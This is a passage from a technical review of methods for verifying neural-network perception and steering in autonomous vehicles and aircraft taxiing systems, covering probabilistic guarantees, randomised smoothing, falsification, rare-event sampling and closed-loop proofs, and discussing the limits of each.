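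Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − η.

If two inputs are within distance ε of each other, their outputs must differ by at most k times as much as the inputs do, except in a share η of such pairs. For example, a steering network might satisfy this for all but one in 100,000 pairs of similar images.

To check a property of pairs of inputs, one method places two copies of the network side by side, so that each pair becomes one input to the combined network. A sound analysis then works back from the outputs to find regions that contain every possible violation, which rules out most of the input space. The analysis is approximate, so these regions also contain harmless pairs. Random sampling within the regions then estimates how much of their probability consists of real violations.

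*Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) combines the two methods because plain sampling may need a prohibitive number of trials to measure a rare violation, and symbolic analysis can avoid many of them. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments. Its algorithm compares a sampled estimate directly with the threshold η, without a confidence interval, so a positive answer is neither a proof nor a guarantee with a stated confidence.

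*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a tool that tries to map where a network is safe. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box in the input space. If all the outputs are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all are unsafe, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats this on each half until the boxes reach a minimum size.

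If more than a share 1 − R of a box is unsafe, the chance that all n samples are safe is below Rⁿ. The same calculation applies to a clean test record, but here the bound must hold for many boxes at once. With 3,500 samples per box, Marzari and colleagues can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that no box labelled safe is more than 0.5% unsafe, for up to 10,000 boxes.

On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe labelled 97.47% of the input space safe, in 2,462 boxes, after 27 seconds. A million random samples gave an estimate of 99.25% in 0.6 seconds but didn't show where the safe areas are. On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.50% safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method found 79.1% in 234 minutes.

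These boxes are not certified. The permitted 0.5% is a share of a box's volume, so the failure rate in operation could be much higher if the unsafe points lie where most real inputs fall. A sound verifier could check the boxes afterwards. Marzari and colleagues did this in two cases where the tool had labelled the whole input space safe, and the verifier confirmed both results.

**Finding a limit that the system can meet.** SAVER, a toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), starts from a set of acceptable outputs and a required probability. It measures how far each sampled output is inside or outside the set. If too many are outside, it calculates how much larger the set would have to be. It can do this for a network or for a simulation of a whole vehicle, and it offers two formulas for the number of samples:

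- n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2a²) samples are enough to estimate every probability to within a.
- n ≥ (1/Δ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/β) + 1) samples are enough to treat the worst sampled output as a limit that at most a share Δ of future outputs will exceed.

In both formulas, β is the permitted chance of error. If a, Δ and β are all 0.001, the first formula requires 3,800,452 samples and the second requires 12,510. The second needs far fewer because it gives a single cautious limit and does not estimate how the outputs are distributed.

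Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues applied SAVER to a simulated Cessna that taxis by camera, with random noise added to its images. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centre line and had to be within 1 metre of it after travelling 100 metres, with a probability of at least 90%. They ran 381 simulations, which took two hours, and the aircraft did not meet the requirement. The first method widened the limit from 1 metre to 1.9 metres, and the second to 2.25 metres.

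The 1.9-metre limit provides weaker assurance than the 2.25-metre limit. Its calculation allowed an error of 10 percentage points, so an estimated 90% might really be 80%. At 99.9% confidence, the aircraft will be within 1.9 metres at least 80% of the time and within 2.25 metres at least 90% of the time. Both figures apply only to the simulated starting position and type of noise.

### Randomised smoothing

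Randomised smoothing uses samples to obtain a certificate for a single input, even for networks too large for a verifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in 2019. It turns the network into a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a vote.

The vote is stable because a small change to the input barely changes the collection of noisy copies. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability p of more than one half on each noisy copy. If the input moves by a distance d, that probability cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The class therefore keeps its majority for every input within the radius

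R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

This theorem is deterministic, but nobody knows p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Run the network on a few noisy copies and choose the most common class.
2. Run it on a fresh, larger set of noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit on p.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it in the formula and report the class and radius. Otherwise, abstain.

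For example, σ might be 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same class, p is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.61. If only 520 of 1,000 agree, the lower limit on p is below one half, so the classifier abstains and the input is not certified. More samples have a limited benefit, since even 100,000 copies that all agreed would increase the radius only to 0.95.

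The radius is a straight-line distance between two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 2/255 moves it a distance of 0.43, so a radius of 0.61 covers every change of up to 2/255 per number. The same radius allows less change per pixel in a larger image, because more pixels add to the distance.

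The certificate is statistical, and in this example it has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. It applies to the vote rather than the original network, so the deployed system has to use the vote. A steering system that makes five decisions a second, each based on 1,000 noisy copies, would need 5,000 network runs a second. Developers usually have to train the network on noisy images, which tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images.

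### Searching for failures before trying to prove safety

Trying to prove a false property wastes time, and a quick search may reveal a counterexample. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends running a formal verifier only after a search for failures has found none.

Some tools alternate between proofs and samples. VERAPAK divides the input space into regions and passes them to separate programs that search for attacks or attempt proofs. A region that straddles the boundary between two decisions can keep being returned as "unknown", so the tool could in principle continue splitting forever. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) uses a formal model of the splitting procedure to prove that it stops and is sound. The search and proof programs still need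 their own guarantees.

**Guided falsification.** Falsification means looking for conditions that make a system break its requirement. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera. The tests varied six things in a flight simulator: the aircraft's starting position (two numbers) and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centre line and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there until the 30-second run ended.

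They began with random sampling. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55% of the time and left the runway in 9.1%. The runs covered a deliberately wide range of starting conditions, so these figures don't estimate the failure rate in normal taxiing. The failures occurred in the early morning, at an intersection with another runway, and on clear afternoons.

The afternoon failures were surprising because the images were bright. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, so they switched off shadows in the simulator, and the erratic performance disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network rather than the steering controller.

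Retraining on images from a wider range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%. VerifAI then ran a guided search of about 1,200 simulations on the retrained system. This search uses each result to shift later tests towards conditions that cause failures. It placed 79% of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, where the intersection is. A version with extra training images from the difficult parts of the runway reached an 86% success rate and left the runway in 0.5% of runs.

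**Rare-event simulation.** When tests oversample failures, as in a guided search, the share of runs that fail is higher than the normal failure rate. The standard way to estimate the normal rate is importance sampling, which divides each result by how much the test increased its probability. If p(τ) is the normal probability of a run τ and q(τ) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as p(τ)/q(τ) instead of 1. Suppose a failure normally happens once in a million runs, and the test conditions make it happen in half of runs. Each failure then counts as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. About 50 failures in 100 test runs give an average of 0.000001, the correct rate.

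Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied adaptive sampling to a simulated car that must brake when the vehicle in front stops. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. After 1,000 runs to learn which detection errors lead to a crash, their method produced 52 crashes in 100 runs and an estimated crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

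A simpler method, which made the detector miss the vehicle half the time, caused even more crashes (748 in 1,000 runs). But its estimate of the crash probability was about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, lower by a factor of around 10²⁹. It produced very improbable crashes and missed the more likely ones, so finding many failures does not make an estimate accurate.

Even 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not credible as a crash rate for a real car. The simulation treats detection errors in successive frames as independent after accounting for a few factors, such as the distance and type of the vehicle ahead. But fog or glare can cause the same error in every frame. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out the weather and the time of day.

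In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be broken into six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance, which is easy to measure. Their method moves gradually from ordinary conditions to failures, using gradients to find the direction in which safety gets worse. A neural network reshapes the search space so that consecutive stages overlap more, which makes the probability of each stage easier to estimate.

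They compared it with plain sampling and with multilevel splitting, an older staged method, using the same number of simulations for each. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true failure rate, calculated from their mean-square errors over ten trials.

| Simulated system | True failure rate | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
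| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |

The advantage is large for the rockets but modest for the hill-climbing car, whose failures occupy an irregular region that is hard to explore. Multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling on the car. The guarantees for neural bridge sampling are statistical and assume a very large sample and a thorough search of the space. If the search misses a separate group of failures, the estimate will be too low.

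The hill-climbing car also shows why it is worth sampling conditions that a proof does not cover. Other researchers had formally verified its neural network controller for every starting position in a range, but only for a car starting at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed in about 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

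## What did certification find between the test drives of a self-driving car?

Each lap in the fog study used one strength of fog, night or low sun, while the proofs covered every strength from clear weather up to that one. Ghalan and colleagues drove and verified every network, so they could compare each proof with what the car did.

### Four small steering networks

To keep verification fast, the researchers trained a large "teacher" network for each road and smaller "students" to imitate it. They verified only the students, which have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. During training, each network repeatedly drove the route. Whenever the car wandered, a conventional controller calculated the correct steering, and the researchers added these corrections to the training data for the next round.

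On each road, the clear-trained student network learned only from clear weather, while the mixed-trained one learned from clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The researchers verified a network only after it had stayed in its lane in every condition it had learned from.

The arterial road has tighter bends than the highway, with a minimum radius of 22–27 metres compared with 45–63 metres. Low sun changes the arterial images more than fog or night does, because the surrounding terrain puts the whole road in shadow. At night the simulator turns on the headlights, which brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker.

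### The disturbance set

The researchers defined the blends of each pair of clear and disturbed images as

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

If a patch of road has brightness 0.6 in clear weather and 0.8 in fog, it has brightness 0.7 at s = 0.5. All the pixels change with s, so the verifier handles one unknown number instead of thousands.

The verifier used CROWN, the linear relaxation method. To tighten its bounds, the researchers split the range of s into 16 sub-intervals and kept the worst result. With only four sub-intervals, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the tolerance, which would have ruled out a certificate. The more elaborate α-CROWN took far longer and gave almost no improvement.

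Exact answers are also possible for a set like this. Along a straight line of inputs, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight segments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every point where the segments meet. The highest and lowest outputs occur at those points or at the ends of the line.

Ghalan and colleagues had first tried to generate fog with a standard physical formula. The formula reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well (R² = 0.848 on the road area), but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They also considered a dataset of real photographs that pairs bad weather with clear weather, but the photographs in each pair came from separate drives, so the camera position and the scene also differed.

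### From lane margin to steering tolerance

To convert the car's lane margin of 0.668 metres into a steering limit, suppose the steering is wrong by a constant small angle Δδ. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L then turns at (v/L)Δδ radians per second. After t seconds its heading is wrong by (v/L)Δδt, so it moves sideways at v times that angle. Over T seconds, the total sideways drift is

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L.

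The speed is 8.94 metres per second, the wheelbase is 3.005 metres, and the researchers set T to 1.85 seconds. A drift of 0.668 metres then corresponds to a steering error of 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The researchers first compared this tolerance with the steering deviation on the worst single image, but that test rejected networks that drive well, so they switched to the average deviation along the route. On the arterial road they used 133 positions, one for every eighth steering decision (every 1.6 seconds). The strength s can take a different value at each position, and the verifier certifies the network if no choice of strengths pushes the average beyond the tolerance in either direction.

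Compared with testing ten strengths at each of 133 positions, the proof adds coverage of the strengths between those ten. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the ten strengths make 10¹³³ combinations, which nobody could drive or sample, but this overstates the proof's advantage. Each position has its own strength, so the worst average is the average of the worst values at each position. Running the network on 1,330 blended images would therefore find the worst of those combinations.

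### How the proofs compared with the drives

Each proof took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating the corresponding drives. The table leaves out the four clear-weather cases, whose certificates are vacuous. The proof measures deviation from the clear image, and in clear weather that deviation is always zero.

| Network | Condition | Highway: largest drift | Highway: proof | Arterial: largest drift | Arterial: proof |
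|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained | Fog | 0.40 m | Certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| Clear-trained | Night | Left lane | Not certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| Clear-trained | Low sun | Left lane | Not certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| Mixed-trained | Fog | 0.11 m | Certified | 0.59 m | Not certified |
| Mixed-trained | Night | 0.26 m | Certified | 0.30 m | Not certified |
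| Mixed-trained | Low sun | 0.16 m | Certified | 0.67 m | Certified |

The verification results matched the test drives in 10 of the 12 cases. The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases and left it in five of the seven uncertified cases.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mixed-trained networks had already passed their drives, so none could have received a certificate and then left its lane. The researchers also chose the averaging method and fitted the 1.85 seconds on the highway, so the six highway results are not an independent test. On the arterial road, where they reused both unchanged, the proofs and drives agree in four of six cases.

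A much simpler rule, that a network can handle only the conditions it trained on, matches the test drive results in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is the network trained in clear conditions, which the verifier correctly certified for highway fog.

### Worse at half strength

The main finding was that, on the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering deviation was within the tolerance in full-strength fog and low sun but exceeded it at intermediate strengths. In fog, the deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but reached 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength but reached 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. A calculation that covered only full strength would have certified the network for both conditions. A verifier therefore needs to cover the whole range of strengths, even if engineers expect the strongest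 disturbance to be the worst.

However, the test drives had also revealed these problems. In both conditions the car left its lane on every lap, and every lap was at full strength. The intermediate strengths therefore can't explain those failures, although Ghalan and colleagues say they do. At full strength, the calculated deviation was within tolerance, but the car still left its lane.

The clear-trained network's failure in low sun on the highway follows the same pattern. No single strength broke the tolerance there, and the network failed certification only because the strength could vary along the road. So the deviation at the driven strength would have predicted only two of the five failures, both at night. In the other three cases, the verifier was right because of conditions that did not occur during the drive. A network that reacts badly to some conditions in the set may tend to be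 fragile in general, but five failures are too few to establish that.

No network in the study drove cleanly at full strength and then broke the tolerance at a single weaker strength. The researchers did not run test drives at the intermediate strengths, which they leave for future work.

The fog result also depends heavily on the assumed reaction time, T. For a given steering error, the drift grows with T², so reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the figure of 1.01 just below 1. The low-sun figure of 1.87 would stay above 1 for any T longer than about 1.35 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues checked that the highway verdicts hold over a wide range of T, including the 1.5 seconds that human drivers typically take to react to a surprise. At 1.5 seconds, the arterial fog figure would be 0.66 and the low-sun figure 1.23.

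### Uncertified networks that stayed in lane

The test drives and certification disagreed twice, both times about the mixed-trained network on the arterial road. The network drove cleanly in fog and at night but was not certified for either condition. Each drive used one strength of fog or darkness for the whole road, and no single strength made the network exceed the tolerance. The proof also covered cases where the strength can change at every position.

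The researchers found sequences of strengths that push the steering error beyond the tolerance, with average deviations of 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and −1.210 times at night. The sign shows the direction of the error. Because these sequences are counterexamples, a tighter verifier could not have certified the network for this set.

It is less clear that they matter on a real road. Fog does come in patches, and street lamps break up the darkness, but in these sequences the strength can jump every 14 metres to whatever value pushes the car furthest in the same direction. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would make the set more realistic.

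The refusal in fog still looks like a reasonable warning, since the car came within about 7 centimetres of the lane's edge. The researchers also trained 16 more mixed-trained networks for the arterial road and drove 83 laps with them under a stricter pass mark. None of the networks passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it. The refusal at night is harder to defend, because the car drifted at most 0.30 metres, less than the 0.40 metres it drifted in clear weather.

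The certificate for low sun on the same road is more worrying than either refusal, because the car used its entire margin of 0.67 metres despite the certificate. One reason is that the tolerance assigns the whole lane margin to the disturbance, as if the car would otherwise stay exactly in the centre. Setting aside the 0.40 metres that this network already drifts in clear weather would have made the tolerance about 60% smaller. That would be cautious, since the largest clear-weather drift and the largest disturbance may occur at different places, but the existing tolerance makes no allowance for this drift.

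### From the proved property to the road

The verifier proves a limit on the average steering deviation over a set of blended images. Concluding from this limit that the car stays in its lane requires several assumptions.

Certification averages the steering error over a lap of more than three minutes, but the tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. Suppose a shadow makes the network steer left by ten times the tolerance at 10 consecutive positions and has no effect at the other 123. The average is 100/133, or 0.75 of the tolerance, so the network passes even though the error lasts 16 seconds, long enough to take the car out of its lane. Errors to the left on one stretch can also cancel errors to the right on another. Averaging over 1.85 seconds would avoid these problems, but it would cover only one or two positions, which is close to the single-image test that rejected good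 networks.

The proof uses images recorded at fixed points on the route. If the car drifts, its camera records the lane from a different position, and the network may correct the drift or make it worse. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) describes an algorithm that could help. For scenes made of many small, blurred blobs of colour, it calculates upper and lower limits on every pixel across a continuous range of camera positions.

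Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, go further by recalculating the possible images as the system moves. They divide the scene into objects, work out how each one shifts or rotates in the image, and carry the resulting limits through the controller and the physics to the next time step. So far they have applied this to three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not to driving.

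A half-strength fog blend can make distant objects much clearer than fog half as dense would. Suppose that in full fog, 90% of the light from a nearby lane marking reaches the camera, but only 10% from a distant one. In the usual physical model, light fades exponentially with distance, so fog half as dense would let through the square roots of these shares, about 95% and 32%. The half-strength blend keeps 95% and 55%. The low-sun blend has a similar problem, because it darkens the whole road at once, while real shadows move across the road as the sun sinks. The researchers could check how much the fog mismatch matters by rendering thinner fog in the simulator and comparing the network's steering on those images with its steering on the blends.

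### Other proofs about driving networks

Most earlier work on steering let every pixel vary independently. *PRIMA* (2021) reports certified limits on the steering angle for a network with more than 100,000 neurons, about the size of the teacher networks that Ghalan and colleagues chose not to verify. On unaltered photographs, the predicted angle was wrong by 7.37 degrees on average. When every pixel could change by 1/255, the certified worst-case error averaged 10.17 degrees. At 2/255, the certified range of steering angles was 16.54 degrees wide. The network's size therefore did not prevent verification, but the limits were wide even for changes nobody would notice.

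In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues had less success with a small robot that follows a track made of Lego road plates. The robot's network has 234,136 weights and marks the centre of the track in an image 112 pixels wide. When each pixel could change by up to 0.001 on the normalised scale, the calculated bounds on the horizontal position were pixels 9 and 107. At 0.01, the bounds spanned the full width of the image. Training the network to satisfy the robustness property barely changed these bounds. Bukhari and colleagues attribute the wide ranges to the network's sensitivity, but a verification method that overestimates the range could also produce them.

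*Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) also studies imperceptible changes to images, and its guarantees are probabilistic.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a learned set of images instead. They trained a network to compress each camera image from a driving simulator into eight numbers and reconstruct the image from them. For each type of steering command, they took the region of compressed values that corresponds to it. The verifier checked the steering for every image that the network can reconstruct from that region. One property it checked was that the controller never steers to the negative side on images that call for positive steering.

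They tested two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, on five such properties. With clean images, the verifier proved all five for both controllers, in less than a second each. When brightness could also vary from 80% to 120% of normal, the verifier could no longer prove one property for NvidiaNet, that the steering command stays between 0.1 and 0.4. For ResNet18, it proved all five properties up to a range of 60% to 140%, but could not prove two of them at 50% to 150%, including the one about never steering to the wrong side.

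These sets contain changes large enough for a driver to see, and they cover many road scenes at once, whereas each blend covers one recorded view. But the proofs apply to reconstructed images, which can omit details that a real camera would capture. Parameshwaran and Wang did not compare the proofs with test drives, so they have no result like the 10-out-of-12 one for judging the proofs.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) used image blends before the steering study did. In *DeepCert*, they modelled haze by blending a traffic-sign image with a single colour. They looked for the smallest amount of haze that makes a classifier misread the sign, both by testing individual strengths and with a complete verifier. The two methods gave the same threshold for all 30 images compared, so the verifier found no failures at weaker strengths that testing had missed.

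The thresholds also show that robustness to pixel changes can reveal little about robustness to weather. For one sign, two classifiers tolerated the same tiny change per pixel (0.002), but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other (0.451 compared with 0.225).

If a network fails on some blends of two images, engineers may be able to repair it for all of them. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that changes a network's weights so that it gives the correct answer at every point on the line between two images. The test case was a classifier of handwritten digits that was right on only 20% of the foggy images used. The method repaired it on up to 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy one. Ordinary retraining could usually correct the sampled points on those lines, but gave no guarantee for the points between them.

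## How does a result about a perception network become a claim about the whole system?

In the steering study, one network chose the steering angle directly. Many systems instead use a network to estimate where the vehicle is and a separate controller to decide what to do. The system can then fail even when the network satisfies the property specified for it, and the controller can correct some of the network's mistakes.

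TaxiNet is a Boeing taxiing system that Fremont and colleagues tested with VerifAI. Its network takes a 360-by-200-pixel camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The designers scaled the network's estimates to stay within these limits, so the estimated distance never exceeds 8 metres, whatever the image. The aircraft can still leave the taxiway, because the network may estimate 1 metre when the true distance is 7.

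Conversely, a wrong estimate near the centre line does no harm if the next few are accurate, because the controller then brings the aircraft back.

### Following every possible path

Closed-loop reachability is the most direct way to prove that a system is safe. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as every position within 4 metres of the centre line, and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step. It repeats this for each later step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe from every state in the starting set, for the number of steps checked.

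The calculation needs a limit on the perception error. Suppose a controller removes half of the estimated distance from the centre line at each step, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres. If the aircraft is at most r metres from the line now, it is at most

0.5r + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5r + 1

metres from it after the next step. Starting from 4 metres, the limits are 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching 2. The aircraft never comes near the 8-metre edge, even if the network is wrong by 2 metres in the same direction in every frame.

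*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the general version for linear systems, with an extra term for outside disturbances. A verifier first calculates a limit on how far a disturbed image can move the network's estimate, and the reachability calculation then uses that limit. The limit leaves out any error the network makes on the undisturbed image, which Wang and colleagues assume is zero because they say bounding it is generally very difficult. They tested the two halves separately, and the network in their perception example classifies handwritten digits as odd or even and is not used to control anything.

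This method does not work directly with camera images, for two reasons. First, nobody has a formula for the image a camera will record from each position, because the image also depends on the light, the weather and the surroundings. Second, at every step the verifier would have to bound the network's output for every image possible from any position in the current set. Loose bounds make the next set larger, which adds still more images. Such proofs exist for systems with a few simple sensor readings. For images, they have so far relied on simplified scenes, as in the work of Estornell and colleagues, or on an image generator in place of the camera.

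### Working out which errors the controller can tolerate

A contract is a condition on the network's estimates. Engineers prove that the controller and the aircraft's motion are safe whenever the condition holds, and separately look for evidence that the network meets it. This avoids the need to model images.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate such a condition automatically for TaxiNet. Their simplest model has three positions (left, centre and right), three headings (left, straight and right) and three commands (turn left, go straight and turn right). The calculation has four steps:

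1. Assume that every estimate is correct and check that the aircraft is safe. It was, so any failure must come from perception.
2. Assume the worst, so that the network may report any of the nine combinations of position and heading, whatever the truth is.
3. Work backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that lead to them.
4. Forbid those estimates and allow everything else.

The result is the weakest assumption about the perception system under which the modelled aircraft stays safe. Any perception system that violates it can cause a failure. The table shows which estimates the assumption allows in three situations.

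| True position and heading | Estimates allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | All 9 | No single command can cause a failure from here |
| Right, straight | 6 of 9 | The controller must not turn right |
| Right, pointing right | 3 of 9 | The controller must turn left |

In the last row, two of the three allowed estimates are wrong. One puts the aircraft in the centre, pointing right, and the other puts it on the right, pointing straight. Both are harmless because they still make the controller turn left. An ordinary accuracy score gives them the same weight as a mistake that sends the aircraft off the taxiway.

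The weakest assumption doesn't depend on the network, the camera or the weather, because step 2 assumes nothing about them. Completing the argument requires showing that TaxiNet satisfies this assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible, because it would have to cover every image the camera might record. Engineers can instead monitor the assumption while the aircraft is moving, or test how often the network satisfies it.

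A monitor cannot compare an estimate with the aircraft's true position, because the system relies on the network to find that position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived a stricter version of the condition that uses only the sequence of estimates. In their model, the starting point is known and the motion is exact, so the estimates determine the commands, which in turn determine the aircraft's position. The monitor stops the system as soon as an estimate would lead to a dangerous command.

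This stricter condition can be much simpler than the system it protects. In the three-position model, it has 7 states, while the controller and aircraft together have 99. With 101 positions, the counts are 301 and 92,709, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed that the monitored system never reaches an unsafe state in the model. However, the chance that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. At their published error rates, the monitor would stop about 8% of journeys within the first two decisions. The guarantee also depends on the motion model. A real aircraft doesn't move in exact steps, so the position implied by past commands would gradually drift from the true one.

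In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) tested how often a lane-detection network meets a similar condition in a simulated electric vehicle. They divided the vehicle's positions and headings into regions and fitted a formula for the network's typical estimate in each, which accounts for any consistent bias. They then calculated how far an estimate could be from the typical one before the controller's response might break the requirement, so estimates within that distance are proven safe.

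In some conditions, more than 90% of the network's estimates were close enough, but in other regions the match was poor. The tracking error was required never to grow from one step to the next, which is stricter than requiring the vehicle to stay in its lane, so a poor match doesn't necessarily mean that the vehicle would leave it. The 90% is also not the probability that the system is safe, because Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and conditions evenly, and real driving would produce a different mix.

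### A conditional proof for an Audi network

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, combines a proof about an Audi network with a monitor inside that network. The network uses camera images to calculate the next point the car should drive to, as a backup for the main perception system. The researchers wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

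Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small additional network to recognise such roads from the values of neurons near the end of the main network. The verifier then had to analyse only the last few layers, searching for neuron values at which the additional network detects a right-hand bend and the main network's suggested steering is far left.

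If the neurons could take any values, the verifier might find counterexamples that correspond to no real road. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the search to the range of values seen with the training data, from a section of the German A9 motorway. If a neuron's value ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, for example, the proof covers only that range, and a monitor in the car raises a warning when the value falls outside it. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so they also recorded the range of differences between neighbouring neurons.

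With these limits, the verifier proved that the network never suggests far left on a right-hand bend. It could not prove the same for going straight on, which would also take the car off the road. Cheng and colleagues suspect a weakness in the network but report no counterexample from a real image.

The monitor checks only one of the proof's two assumptions. The other is that the additional network recognises every right-hand bend. If that network misses a share γ of cases, the proof doesn't cover them, and the guarantee becomes statistical. The approach didn't work for some properties. An additional network trained to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the main network had already discarded that information.

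### Replacing the camera and network with error rates

A contract separates acceptable estimates from dangerous ones, but it doesn't give the chance that the system will fail. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates that chance by replacing TaxiNet's camera and network with a table of probabilities. The method builds on DeepDECS, which uses similar tables to design controllers.

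They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and sorted the answers into five positions, each 3.2 metres wide, and three headings. They then made a confusion matrix for each, which counts how often the network reported each possible answer for each true one. This is the matrix for heading, with the resulting probabilities in brackets:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
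|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

Each probability is a count divided by the total for its row. When the aircraft is pointing straight, the probability of a correct estimate is

4,748 / (4,748 + 2,139 + 148) = 0.675.

The table's size depends only on the number of positions and headings, so the method works equally well for a network with a thousand weights or a billion.

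The probabilities form part of a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the model draws a position estimate and a heading estimate from the tables, looks up the controller's command and moves the aircraft. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. It does not simulate random runs, so it adds no sampling error of its own. A 30-step calculation took less than 0.1 seconds.

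A short path shows how errors combine. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. The quickest way off the taxiway takes three moves, nearly always to the right:

- The controller wrongly turns right, with probability 0.266. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right.
- The controller goes straight when it should turn left, with probability 0.199, which takes the aircraft to the far right.
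- The controller goes straight again, with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying these gives about 0.9%. The matching path to the left adds less than 0.01%, because the network is much better at recognising when the aircraft is pointing left.

In the model, every turn changes the heading by a whole category and every sideways movement covers a whole 3.2-metre band, so the aircraft leaves the taxiway in almost 1% of its first three moves. A real aircraft would not leave that often. The result is more useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, such as the network's poor performance when the aircraft points right, than for predicting how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

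### Adding a run-time check

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the same model to measure the effect of a run-time check. The check rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, and the system then takes another reading. After 10 rejections in a row, the system stops.

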